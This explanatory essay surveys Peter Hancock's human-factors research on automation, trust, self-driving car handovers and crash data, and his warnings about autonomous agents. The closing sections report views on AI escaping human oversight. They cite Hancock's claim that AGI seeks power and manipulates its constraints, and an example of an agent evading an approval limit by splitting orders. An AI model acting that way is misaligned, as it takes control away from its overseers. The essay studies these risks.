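# Peter A. Hancock's warnings about autonomous agents and artificial general intelligence

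## Who is Peter Hancock, and what does Hancock think machines are for?

Peter A. Hancock is a psychologist at the University of Central Florida who studies how people work with machines. Hancock's research covers driving, flying, mental workload, trust in robots, and how attention fails when people have to watch for rare events. Since the 2010s, much of Hancock's writing has been cautionary. Hancock argues that people should keep some activities for themselves even where a machine could do them, and that machines that learn and act on their own need built-in limits. Hancock also thinks society will probably fail to impose those limits.

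Hancock received a doctorate in human performance in 1983. Hancock is Pegasus Professor and Provost Distinguished Research Professor at the University of Central Florida, and has worked in both its psychology department and its simulation and training institute. Hancock has also been president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's professional body in the United States, and gave the presidential address at its 2000 annual meeting in San Diego.

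Hancock studied how much work to hand over to machines in the laboratory before he took up the question philosophically. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while tracking, monitoring and attacking targets. The computer did none, part or all of the targeting, which meant identifying the target, choosing a weapon and releasing it. The pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, so Hancock could vary the automation of targeting while the other tasks stayed the same. In his more speculative papers, he asks a similar question about whole societies, where automation can't be controlled in this way.

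### The person who watches the machine

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) studies how people interact with machines and work systems, and designs these for human safety, performance and wellbeing. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control that listed what people do better and what machines do better. Early HFE designers in this tradition gave each task to whichever was better at it, as Young recounts in *To automate or not to automate* (2023).

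Later researchers worked out scales of shared control, including a well-known ten-level scale that owes much to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, reproduces a version in a paper on aviation. At level one the person makes every decision without help. At level five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level seven the computer acts first and reports afterwards. At level nine the computer decides whether to tell the person anything.

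Somewhere on the way up this scale, the person stops operating the machine and starts supervising it, monitoring what it does and stepping in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) gives the example of a driver who takes a new car onto the highway, brings it up to speed and presses the autopilot button. The car then steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has read the manual and knows that they are still responsible for driving safely. They must be ready to take over at any moment while having almost nothing to do.

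Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" described the trouble with this in 1983, the year of Hancock's doctorate. The consultancy Human Reliability summarises the paper as saying that automation turns operators into monitors, and that people are poor monitors, especially when they rarely need to step in. It also quotes Hancock's own version, that people who are rarely required to respond will rarely respond when required. Earl Wiener raised a similar worry about aviation in work from 1987. According to MITRE's summary, he found that the critical problems of unautomated systems were workload and fatigue, while those of fully automated systems were boredom, complacency and loss of skill. On this account, automation replaces one set of human problems with another that is harder to see, because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

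Hancock has studied vigilance, the psychologists' term for sustained watching. The longer people keep watch, the more slowly they react and the more signals they miss. This matters more when trouble arrives quickly. In *Driving Into the Future* (2020), Hancock allows that the supervisor of a large container ship may have time to take back control, but doubts that a driver in fast or dense traffic does. Hancock presents this as a paradox. To take over in time, the driver would have to see the danger earlier than normal perception and reaction allow, but a driver who could do that could have dealt with the danger in advance and would not need to take over.

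One remedy Hancock considers resembles level six on the ten-level scale. The car announces that it is taking command, and the driver can stop it by saying no. Pilots call this command by negation. Hancock thinks it might help for a while, but expects that events on the road will eventually move too fast for this exchange.

### Automated and autonomous machines

The driver in the example supervises a machine whose behaviour is at least settled in advance, but Hancock's later warnings concern machines whose behaviour can change. This difference is central to *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), a short paper in the journal *Ergonomics*. Hancock calls a system automated if it carries out largely fixed steps towards outcomes its designers foresaw, and autonomous if it learns and changes with experience, so that its behaviour becomes harder to predict over time.

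A supervisor can study an automated system's rules and usual failures, and that knowledge stays useful. Under this definition, an autonomous system changes over time, so what a supervisor knows about it goes out of date.

An ordinary thermostat is clearly not autonomous, because it turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule doesn't change with use. A thermostat that learns a household's habits and adjusts its schedule to them is autonomous in a small way, though its mistakes can do little harm beyond heating an empty house.

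An aircraft autopilot is far more complex than a thermostat and can fly for hours without anyone touching the controls. By Hancock's definition, a conventional autopilot is still automated, because its designers wrote the rules it uses to hold a height or follow a route, and flying does not change them. In everyday speech, a machine that runs by itself for hours would count as autonomous. A machine can also be hard to predict without learning anything. A crew that has lost track of the autopilot's mode may be baffled by its next move, even though it is following its rules exactly.

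The driverless car is harder to classify. It learns to recognise cyclists from training examples, which suggests an autonomous system. But developers commonly do that training beforehand and send out the results as software updates, so an individual car may learn nothing while driving. The car therefore looks automated over a single trip, although the fleet looks autonomous over several years of updates. Hancock also argues that no vehicle will ever be completely autonomous, because each will belong to a transport network that has to track where it is, where it came from and where it is going.

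Present-day AI agents are the hardest case for Hancock's definition. Such an agent is typically a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that receives a goal and then chooses its own steps, runs software and reacts to the results. The developer usually fixes the underlying model before release, so the agent may not learn anything lasting while it works, beyond any notes it can store. Yet nobody wrote out its steps, and the person who set the goal often cannot say how the agent will pursue it. Under Hancock's definition, a machine learns and becomes unpredictable as a result. In an AI agent, most of the learning happens before the work begins, and the unpredictability appears later, in situations the designers never saw.

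Other writers doubt that there is a line between automated and autonomous machines. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review, argues that machines are deterministic, so whether one counts as automated or autonomous depends on the person dealing with it. On that view, people call a machine autonomous when they cannot see what drives its actions and start to attribute goals and abilities to it. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, went further in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*. He said an autonomous system could simply be a highly automated one, and he traced the history of such systems back to the unmanned balloons with which Austrian forces bombed Venice in 1849.

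Governments and humanitarian bodies have had the same trouble with weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) cites statements by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UK Ministry of Defence that no clear, agreed boundary exists. It accepts that the boundary is blurred but rejects the ministry's explanation that autonomy is subjective, noting that computer scientists who study artificial agents have a fairly clear understanding of how the concepts differ.

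Hancock's version of autonomy holds up better against these objections if it is treated as a matter of degree rather than a strict category. Ito's balloon could not learn, so calling it autonomous leaves out the feature that worries Hancock. The determinism argument is weaker than it seems, because a supervisor has to act on what people can actually predict, and a machine may be deterministic in principle and still surprise everyone who works with it. But the cases above do show that whether a machine changes with experience and whether anyone can foresee what it will do are separate questions, and both are worth asking of any machine.

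### How much automation is too much?

Three years before the paper on limits, Hancock asked a more basic question, which applies to thermostats as much as to agents. *Automation: how much is too much?* (2014) starts from the observation that engineers ask whether they can automate a task, but seldom whether they should.

In the 2020 essay, for example, Hancock criticizes the scale that the car industry uses for driverless vehicles. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. Hancock accepts that the scale is useful as a description but objects that the industry has come to treat it as a plan. Because the numbers rise from 0 to 5, each level can seem like an improvement and level 5 can seem like the goal, so nobody has to argue that full automation is desirable. Hancock asks what need driverless cars meet when the world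 already has plenty of people who can drive. They would meet a need for blind people, but Hancock is right to ask the question.

After discussing the habits of engineers, Hancock predicts in the 2014 paper that automating every technical function without limit would eventually damage the basic quality of human life. The argument depends mainly on this premise, which is a judgement, since Hancock describes the paper as a work of synthesis and reports no experiment. He explains his reasons more fully in the essay on driving. Controlling a car gives people a sense of their own competence, and it gives some of them joy. Driving is also among the last everyday activities that require continuous skilled movement, as most others have been reduced to clicks and button presses. Hancock expects employers to absorb the free time that automation promises, so that former drivers work during their commute.

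If the prediction is right, some activities ought to be exempt. The 2014 paper looks for candidates among tasks, pursuits and pastimes, so the exemption is meant to cover paid work as well as hobbies. Hancock has made the fullest case for exempting driving, which is a livelihood for some people and a pleasure for others. Hancock calls it a "wedge" issue because a society that gives up driving will find it easier to give up other things.

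The step from prediction to exemption has a gap, however. Even if automating everything would be ruinous, automating any one task might do no noticeable harm. Hancock seems to accept this, because the paper's answer to its own title is "it depends", and it calls each designer's decision about what to automate, and when, "critical and fateful". That is a heavy responsibility for someone who decides about one braking system or one checkout till and has no say over how much is automated overall.

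*To automate or not to automate* gives a clearer answer to the narrower question of when to automate safety-critical systems. Under its cliff-edge principle, designers should hold automation back until it can take over a task completely. Either the person or the machine should be in control, because partial automation harms performance. This would solve the problem of the bored driver on the highway, but it would not satisfy Hancock. A machine that could take over driving completely would meet the principle and might still take away something that people would be worse off without.

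Hancock argues that people can choose how much to take part in an activity only while automating it stays optional. Bakeries have not stopped people from baking, and a driver who enjoys driving can leave the autopilot off, but he gives several reasons to think automation will not stay optional on the roads. In his account, change comes first in commercial transport, where the pressure to cut inefficiency is greatest and a lorry driver has little say in whether the employer buys driverless lorries. Private drivers are affected later, because planners who want traffic to flow efficiently have reason to restrict human drivers to certain roads or hours. Meanwhile, a generation grows up that has never driven and does not miss it, and eventually children do not know what a driver was.

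The same essay contains evidence on the other side. People buy cars partly for the pleasure of owning them, old vehicles stay on the road for a long time, and Hancock expects a prolonged transition. Even at the end of it, some enthusiasts will go on driving in a few places, much as hobbyists still run steam trains, so the choice to drive would shrink but not quite disappear. Unlike baking, though, driving puts other people at risk. If driverless cars turned out to be much safer, those people would have a strong claim against the driver's enjoyment. Hancock calls any real reduction in collisions morally laudable, but disputes that anyone had yet produced data showing one by comparing people and machines under the same conditions. The exemption for driving therefore depends partly on a safety record. For activities that people can carry on alone, such as baking or gardening, the reply that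 nobody is forced to use the machine seems to me sufficient, but it is much weaker wherever people share a road, an employer or a network.

### A purpose for technology

Deciding what to automate depends on what automation is meant to achieve, a question Hancock had taken up in *Mind, Machine and Morality: Toward a Philosophy of Human-Technology Symbiosis* (2009). The book includes a chapter called "Teleology for technology", teleology being the study of purposes. Hancock complains that technology advances without a purpose and that no hidden hand steers it towards the general good. In the words of the book's description, "no one is directing this enterprise".

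Hancock's remedy is to join purpose to process, so that people who ask how to build something also have to say what it is for. Hancock presents the book as a descendant of Francis Bacon's "Great Instauration", the seventeenth-century plan to rebuild human knowledge from its foundations, but puts human-machine systems at the centre. In Hancock's view, technology and biology together determine what human beings will become, so choosing a machine also means choosing, in a small way, what kind of people to be. Hancock holds that progress can be rational only if people make their purpose explicit.

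Hancock's later papers indicate that machines should help people live well, which includes doing some things for themselves. In 2014 Hancock uses the quality of human life as the measure of a machine's purpose. In 2017 Hancock asks practitioners to put users' concerns above both technical and financial imperatives. By 2020 the things Hancock considers worth protecting include pleasure, privacy and the freedom to go somewhere without being tracked.

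An economist might object that technology already has millions of purposes, which people express whenever they buy something. The objection becomes more pressing as Hancock's emphasis shifts from the book, where he finds nobody in charge, to the essay on driving, where he repeatedly names profit as the force behind automation. The two accounts are compatible, because profit determines which machines succeed one sale at a time, without anyone being asked to approve the overall result. But Hancock does not say who should state the common purpose instead, or how people who disagree about the good life would settle on one.

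Hancock's warnings about autonomous systems grow out of this diagnosis. An automated machine at least has a purpose given to it by its designers, who foresaw the outcomes it works towards. Once a machine learns and changes, that purpose becomes less secure, and something else has to keep its actions within bounds. Hancock uses an old example from Carisbrooke Castle, where a donkey walking inside a large wheel raised water from a very deep well. Once the donkey had learned the task, it needed hardly any supervision, because the wheel left it so little else to do. In the 2017 paper, Hancock calls for people to design similar constraints that favour human beings into autonomous systems. He has little hope that society will respond, which is consistent with his conclusion eight years earlier that nobody was in charge.

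## What does the research on trust and self-driving cars show?

Hancock spent years measuring what leads people to trust a machine before he wrote his warnings about autonomous systems. Trust affects how closely people watch a machine. Someone who distrusts a robot takes over early or never uses it, while someone who trusts it completely may stop watching it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives two military examples of how soldiers' trust in robots can differ. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. A combat robot called SWORD reached Iraq in 2007 in working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it near danger.

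### What makes people trust a machine?

For a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Hancock and colleagues found 29 reports from 1996 to 2010 on trust in robots. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experiments. The researchers sorted the possible influences on trust into features of the robot, the person and the setting, which included the task and the team.

An effect size measures how strongly two things are related, on a scale that lets researchers compare different studies. For the experiments, the researchers used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The overall *d* was 0.71. If people rate their trust from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20, this means that one group's average is about 14 points higher than the other's. For the correlations,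 the researchers used *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

| Possible influence on trust | Correlation (*r*) | Difference between groups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All influences together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's attributes, such as its personality or human likeness | 0.03 | 0.47 |
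| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| The setting | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The robot's performance mattered most on both measures. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, but they agree closely. The figure for people's own characteristics also comes from two studies, but one found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues therefore warned against concluding that these characteristics do not matter.

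Later work supported that caution. In 2016 Schaefer, Chen, Szalma and Hancock extended the analysis to automation in general, with 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations. In the group comparisons, the effect on trust, on a measure very close to *d*, was 0.53 for features of the automation and 0.49 for features of the person. The correlations differed more, at 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person. Too few studies examined the setting to give a figure. Hancock and colleagues updated the robot analysis in 2021 and this time found significant influences in all three categories.

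Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock then pooled 65 articles on trust in AI in an analysis published online in 2021. The articles covered chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the AI, the person and the setting all predicted trust. The individual influences included the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a human being, and some were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

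That finding suggests one way people could come to overtrust a machine, that is, rely on it more than its performance warrants. If a friendly voice or a human shape raises trust, a designer can make people trust a machine more without improving it. The 2011 experiments also suggest this, since the robot's attributes had a sizeable effect on trust.

However, these averages do not show how common overtrust is, because a high trust rating may be justified by what the machine can do. Nearly all the robot studies asked people to rate their trust once, after a single interaction. Hancock and colleagues note that people do not always act on the trust they report, and that researchers still needed to compare people's perceptions with what the robots could do.

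*A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* comes closer to that problem by looking at the risks people take when they rely on a robot. It recommends improving robots' performance when users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. The support for this recommendation is modest, because only one of the analysis's two statistical models gave a significant result.

### Taking back control of a car

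Hancock (2019), in *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, begins with machines that already run themselves, such as lifts, escalators and airport trams, and then considers what happens when similar machines move onto ordinary roads. He asks who will be responsible when they fail, and worries that the people inside may have to take over. Lift passengers aren't expected to do this, but many automated cars need a driver who can, and Hancock calls human beings "magnificently disqualified" for that job.

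Hancock also expects the public to judge these cars by the people they harm. A slight overall improvement in road safety would be little comfort to the family of someone killed by an automated car.

In *On the future of transportation in an era of automated and autonomous vehicles*, Hancock, Nourbakhsh and Stewart (2019) treated the arrival of automated vehicles as settled. They asked whether the vehicles should be fully automated or stay under some direct human control, how roads would work while both kinds of vehicle shared them, and how the public would keep up with what the cars could do. The last question is closely tied to overtrust, because a single software update can make an owner's knowledge of a car out of date.

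Claims Journal (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 50 metres in the shorter time and almost 700 metres in the longer one. Eriksson and Stanton therefore want designers to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. They also warn against planning ordinary handovers around data from emergencies, when drivers may have had only about seven seconds' notice.

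Part of the difficulty may be that a driver's capacity for attention shrinks when the task becomes easier. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, a journal editorial, attributes this theory to Young and Stanton. The older view is that this capacity is fixed, so a driver who doesn't have to steer has more attention left for watching the road. If Young and Stanton are right, much of that spare attention isn't there when the driver suddenly needs it.

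Drivers can trust a self-driving car highly and still steer poorly just after taking over from it, according to a study announced in *Taking back control* (RAC Foundation, 2019). The drivers made a simulated commute on five days in a car that drove itself but sometimes handed back control. They valued the time this freed and spent much of it on their phones. Their steering after handovers improved during the week, and advice about the traffic around them helped, so training and better displays may solve some of the problem.

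A warning from the car seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment, drivers supervised a car that steered for them and then met a hazard without any alert. About a third reacted late or not at all and crashed, and keeping their hands on the wheel made no difference. In a companion experiment, the car prompted drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and all of them did. These results count against cars that rely on the driver to notice their mistakes, and are much more favourable to cars that can detect their own limits in time.

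### Is the warning a "faulty narrative"?

The journal *Ergonomics* published several replies to "Some pitfalls". The sharpest came from Joost de Winter, a human factors researcher in the Netherlands, who asked whether the field had been telling a faulty narrative and admitted that he had told it too. According to de Winter, Hancock dwells on the accidents automation causes and hardly mentions those it prevents. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, mostly because of human error. Automatic emergency braking, a simple form of automation, already reduces crashes substantially. De Winter argued that researchers could harm public health if they frighten people away from better systems.

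De Winter also questioned the evidence that people are poor monitors. Much of it goes back to laboratory tasks with very faint signals, such as Norman Mackworth's 1948 test, in which people watched a light move around a circle of 100 lights and had to notice when it jumped two steps instead of one. In a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Binford, people listened for a slightly louder hiss in background noise. They missed about 70 per cent of the signals when the difference was 0.6 decibels, but only about 1 per cent when it was 2.1 decibels. So people can keep watch for a long time if the signal is clear enough. De Winter's point is fair, but the drivers who crashed without a warning were facing a hazard on the road, which suggests that the laboratory tasks do not explain the whole problem.

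De Winter's best argument is that a driver who fails to see a stationary obstacle will hit it when driving by hand, but in an automated car will hit it only if the automation fails at the same moment.

An example with invented figures shows where this holds. Suppose an ordinary driver misses one hazard in 1,000. The automation also misses one in 1,000, and the driver, who now trusts it, misses half of those. Together they miss one hazard in 2,000, half as many as the driver alone. If the automation instead misses one in 100, together they miss one in 200, five times as many as the driver alone. The pitfalls and the benefits can therefore both be real, and the balance depends on how good the automation is and how much it reduces the driver's attention.

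Mica Endsley, known for research on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next), also replied. Endsley had argued in 2017 that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its human overseers are to be ready when it fails. This complicates de Winter's preferred remedy, continued improvement of sensors and software, as long as a person serves as the backup. De Winter partly conceded the point and expected human factors to account for a growing share of the remaining accidents.

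Colleen Emmenegger and Donald Norman wrote another reply. Norman had argued since 1990 that the trouble with automation is poor feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. His position offers designers more hope than Hancock's, because a car that keeps its driver informed might avoid many of the pitfalls without giving up any automation. Paul Salmon, who later worked with Hancock on artificial general intelligence, replied in "The Horse Has Bolted!" and urged the field to catch up.

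Hancock published an answer to the replies, in which he found general agreement among them despite disputes over specifics. He thought the larger challenge was to get the field's knowledge out of its journals and into the world. De Winter had quoted Elon Musk's complaints about press coverage of automation, and Hancock sent Musk the article, the replies and his answer. Musk had not responded by the time of publication.

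*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists six pitfalls of automation, including loss of skill and losing track of which mode the car is in, and compares two remedies. One author argues for shared control, in which the driver and the car steer together and the driver feels through the wheel what the car is about to do. Another prefers traded control, in which only one of them drives at a time. They agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

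### What do the crashes show?

Hancock had doubted the safety claims before these exchanges began. *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* (2018) accepts that driver error probably plays a part in more than 90 per cent of US crashes, but calls most comparisons with automated cars uneven or unfair, because researchers count collisions but not the times a collision could have happened and didn't. In the Government Technology version of the essay, Hancock asks whether people crash once in a billion chances or once in a trillion, and compares the problem to working out how many people you did not bump into in a hallway today. Hancock's 2020 essay on driving puts human success at avoiding collisions above 99.9999 per cent.

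Counting chances to crash is less necessary than Hancock suggests. If people and machines drive the same streets in the same conditions, they meet roughly the same number of chances per mile, so crashes per mile are enough to compare them. But Hancock is right to insist on the same conditions, and human drivers are so reliable that improvements are slow to prove. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites federal figures of 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025. The 2024 rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 84 million miles.

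In a 2025 study for the robotaxi company Waymo, Kusano and colleagues compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and on similar types of road. Over 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injury, including serious injury. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The study could not settle whether the cars prevent deaths, because human drivers, at the national rate, would have had fewer than one fatal outcome over the same distance.

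This is close to the comparison Hancock wanted, although Waymo was assessing its own product, using crash reports it must file with the government. Hancock, Kajaks and colleagues (2020) had named third-party testing as one of five critical challenges for vehicle automation, alongside managing failures and winning drivers' trust. Even so, the Waymo results support de Winter's view over Hancock's on the safety of driverless cars. They are not relevant to the handover problem, because a robotaxi passenger does not need to take over the driving.

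The 2019 warnings look much stronger for cars that need a supervising driver. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes experts' concern in autumn 2026 about "automation complacency", in which drivers assume that the car can handle anything. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, praises Tesla's progress but expects its system to get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a mistake once or twice a month. Drivers can get out of the habit of watching when mistakes are that infrequent, but the mistakes still happen often enough to be dangerous.

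Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years before a crash in 2026. He wrongly believed the system was on and bent down to pick up a phone. The car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. A count of crashes with the system running would leave this one out, even though his trust in the system helped cause it.

Individual cases like this cannot show whether supervised cars crash more or less often than ordinary ones. Carscoops also mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with stopping her from hitting a pedestrian. But a driver who cannot see well is also less able to catch the car's mistakes, and these systems still require an alert and capable driver, who is legally liable in a collision. Hancock's question about responsibility therefore has a legal answer, but it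 places the burden on someone whom the automation may have made less ready to act.

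## Why does Hancock expect autonomous agents to act against human wishes?

Hancock's most far-reaching warning concerns machines that no longer have a supervisor. When a driver supervises an automated car, the driver stays responsible for it, however poorly the automation has prepared them to take over. Hancock set out his warning about unsupervised machines in *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions*. The journal *Human–Computer Interaction* published the paper online in 2021 and in print in May 2022, along with short commentaries by other researchers.

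According to Kieslich (2021) in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, Hancock argues that machines are on course to become truly independent agents in the near future. He sees great promise in this prospect, but also serious threats, some of them to humanity's existence. He concludes that people should prepare for harmful actions by these agents and suggests measures they could take.

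### From isles of autonomy to independent agents

Current machines act alone only at certain times and places, and people control them the rest of the time. Hancock calls these stretches of independence "isles of autonomy". Richard Harper, who studies technology and society at Lancaster University, gives the example of a washing machine in his commentary (Harper, *The Intentions of Washing Machines*). The machine can finish a wash without help, but people assemble it, switch it on and eventually take it apart.

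Hancock expects the human share of this arrangement to shrink. *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, by Brill, Bliss and colleagues, includes a statement he wrote for a 2016 conference panel. He observes there that autonomous systems interact less and less with human operators, and that people lose control as this contact declines. Suppose a machine that used to run for an hour between checks now runs for a week, and sends its results to a second machine instead of a person. Two isles have then grown and merged, and nobody looks at the results where a person used to check them.

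In the 2016 statement, Hancock treats automation and autonomy as successive stages of one evolution. He predicts that some automated systems will soon become systems that learn, while others will stay as they are because simple automation is good enough for their jobs. The two kinds will coexist, as simple and complex species do in nature. Hancock compares the process to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison suits software quite well, because a developer can copy what one machine has learned into a million others overnight, whereas no child inherits a parent's skill at driving. Hancock therefore expects machines to evolve many orders of magnitude faster than people, and to become harder to understand as they do.

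He went further in the 2022 paper, whose most important claim, according to Harper, is that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. Many machines already work without human intervention, and self-awareness would separate them from machines that come to act like us.

The early steps of this argument are much easier to verify than the later ones. Anyone can check whether machines are running for longer without help, but nobody has seen a self-aware machine, so the claim that they will arrive is a forecast. The argument also needs a reason why an independent machine's aims would clash with people's, since such a machine could be benign.

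### Who should set the limits?

Hancock had proposed a remedy before the 2022 paper. The 2016 statement and *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* both call for constraints to be "designed, programmed, promulgated and imposed" on autonomous systems. Different people would carry out these steps. If a software agent buys supplies for a hospital, an engineer can design it to ask for approval of orders above a certain sum, and a programmer can make the payment system refuse those orders without approval. But only a regulator or a legislature can require the same limit for every hospital's agent, including those whose makers would prefer to leave it out.

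In the 2017 paper, Hancock asks people in his own profession in particular to argue for limits, because their job is to mediate between people and technology. Arguing is about as much as most of them can do, since they seldom decide what a company builds. Their professional body, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, makes part of the same case in its policy statement *AI guardrails for human use*, which says that people must be able to override an AI system's actions, particularly where safety is at stake. Hancock's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second term as the society's president in 2020–21 and membership of a US Air Force advisory group, begun in 2019, on understanding and avoiding unintended behaviour in autonomous systems. Professional and military institutions were therefore paying attention to the problem, though an advisory group cannot impose anything.

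Hancock says in the 2017 paper that he is "not sanguine" about how society will respond. He is blunter in the 2016 statement, where he says that the time to enact constraints is now, that people will not enact them, and that this failure is another expression of "the vacuity of the human species". He describes himself as wavering between "delusional optimism" and "rational pessimism".

Hancock's statement gives a better reason than its insult to the species. He writes that people tend to pursue what is best for themselves or for a small group, often against the interests of everyone else. Applied to AI companies, this is a familiar economic problem. A company that limits its agent bears all the lost speed and sales itself, while its competitors also benefit from a safer world. Companies are therefore likely to impose fewer limits than society needs.

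People will probably impose some restrictions on autonomous agents. Customers leave a company whose agent empties their accounts, and the businesses that agents deal with have their own reasons to restrict them. An online shop, for example, can decide which requests it will accept from a buying agent. Hancock's reasons therefore don't fully support his prediction that people will not act.

His argument from speed has a similar weakness. If machines change much faster than people, rules may come too late to be useful, but writing them early risks designing them for the wrong machines. A detailed rule from 2016 would probably have been written for driverless cars and military drones, and might have been of little use for a language model that runs software.

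Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher who works with formal logic, criticized the remedy on different grounds. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his commentary as "absent logic-based precision, Hancock's desired avoidance is just wishful thinking". An instruction such as "Do not act against the hospital's interests" is too vague to program until someone has defined those interests and decided what the agent should do when two of them conflict. The approval limit on large orders is precise enough to program, but the agent could satisfy it by splitting one large order into ten small ones.

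Calls for limits have become more common since Hancock made his. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gives twelve arguments against fully autonomous AI, including that it could threaten human existence and sidestep human control. The paper treats the matter as urgent because cases of AI systems with misaligned values are increasing while more people adopt AI, including AI agents.

### The washing machine that will not wash

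Harper's main objection is that nothing shows that learning leads to self-awareness. He knows of no human factors research that demonstrates it, and he says Hancock cites none. He thinks Hancock took the idea from AI researchers, who share it with some cognitive scientists and philosophers.

Harper then asks how anyone would recognise a self-aware machine. He suggests that people show self-awareness when they are conscious of their intentions, as when someone says "I am about to do this" because they want advice. They can also disown an intention or decide against it, so self-awareness involves choice. A self-aware washing machine would have to be able to say that it will not do the washing, perhaps because it would rather be a search engine or do the hoovering. Harper compares it to a teenager, admits that the discussion is becoming fatuous, and says that this is where Hancock's claim leads.

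The example is useful because it raises the question of what a self-aware machine would do differently. But it is now a weak test of self-awareness. Chatbots decline requests every day, often politely and with good reasoning, because their developers trained them to refuse certain things. Few people would now take a machine's saying "I will not do this" as proof of an inner life. Harper would probably reply that a trained refusal is not a choice, since he also requires a machine to be wilful and able to walk away. But then an observer could not tell whether a machine is self-aware just from what it says.

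Harper's second objection is that older AI failed because it aimed at general intelligence, while newer AI succeeds because it sticks to particular tasks. He sides with statisticians, who think a model is useful only for a well-defined purpose, over computer scientists, who think of a program as separate from its data and so think it could be applied to anything. Search engines, for example, are good because they only search. Other successful tools are also specialised: intelligent hoovers do not help with slides, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, does not drive the car.

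This was a reasonable description of the products around him but a poor prediction of what came next. General-purpose models are now widely used, and a single model can search the web, write a program and improve a set of slides. Their developers still relied on learning from data. They trained very large models on very broad data, and a wide range of abilities followed. Hancock was therefore closer to the truth than Harper about the direction of the technology. But the success of these models does not support the claim about self-awareness, because a machine can be good at many things without being aware of any of them.

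Kieslich, a social scientist, focuses on the public rather than on whether machines will surpass human intelligence. He agrees with Hancock that AI's growth is unstoppable, but argues that public opinion will affect how autonomous agents enter society. People may expect too much of these agents if they see mainly the opportunities, or become too afraid if they see mainly the dangers. Hancock mainly describes society as failing to respond, and Kieslich's argument fills that gap. If voters and customers can become too frightened of a technology, they can also demand limits on it. Kieslich's point also raises a problem for Hancock, because a warning about the end of humanity may produce the kind of fear that leads to bad rules.

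The phrase "look forward to" in the title of Carroll's commentary, *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?* (2022), can mean either to expect something or to welcome it. Hancock expects autonomous machines but has grave doubts about welcoming them. The title of another commentary, Kaptelinin's *The social production of technological autonomy* (2022), presents autonomy as something society produces. This fits poorly with Hancock's comparison to evolving species, because species evolve without anyone's permission, while an AI agent can usually reach a bank account only if somebody has given it access.

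Paul Salmon, who had told the field that it had acted too late on automated driving, also wrote a commentary. He shared Hancock's alarm and had already worked with him on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve complex problems in about as many domains as humans can.

### Hancock's reply and the autonomy paradox

Hancock replied in the same issue with *Advisory adumbrations about autonomy's acceptability*, which is eighteen pages long, compared with three or four for a typical commentary. An adumbration is a faint outline of something still to come, so the title refers to advice about a future that nobody can yet see clearly.

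His views had not softened by 2023, when he and nine other researchers each described what they considered the main risks of AGI. Hancock wrote that AGI tends to express ever more of "the will to power", the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase for a basic drive in living things to grow, overcome resistance and dominate. He expected AGI to produce independent and unforeseen behaviour within its constraints while also trying to manipulate those constraints. Such a drive would bring AGI into conflict with people, because seeking more power will eventually mean seeking some that people hold.

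In the same answer, Hancock describes what he calls the autonomy paradox. Companies and others promote AGI as a way to increase human autonomy, but human autonomy diminishes as machine autonomy expands. He adds that this is a general tendency, and that a gain for the machine does not always mean an equal loss for a person. He thinks many groups take part in the deception, some openly and some without saying so, and that people keep an illusion of growing choice.

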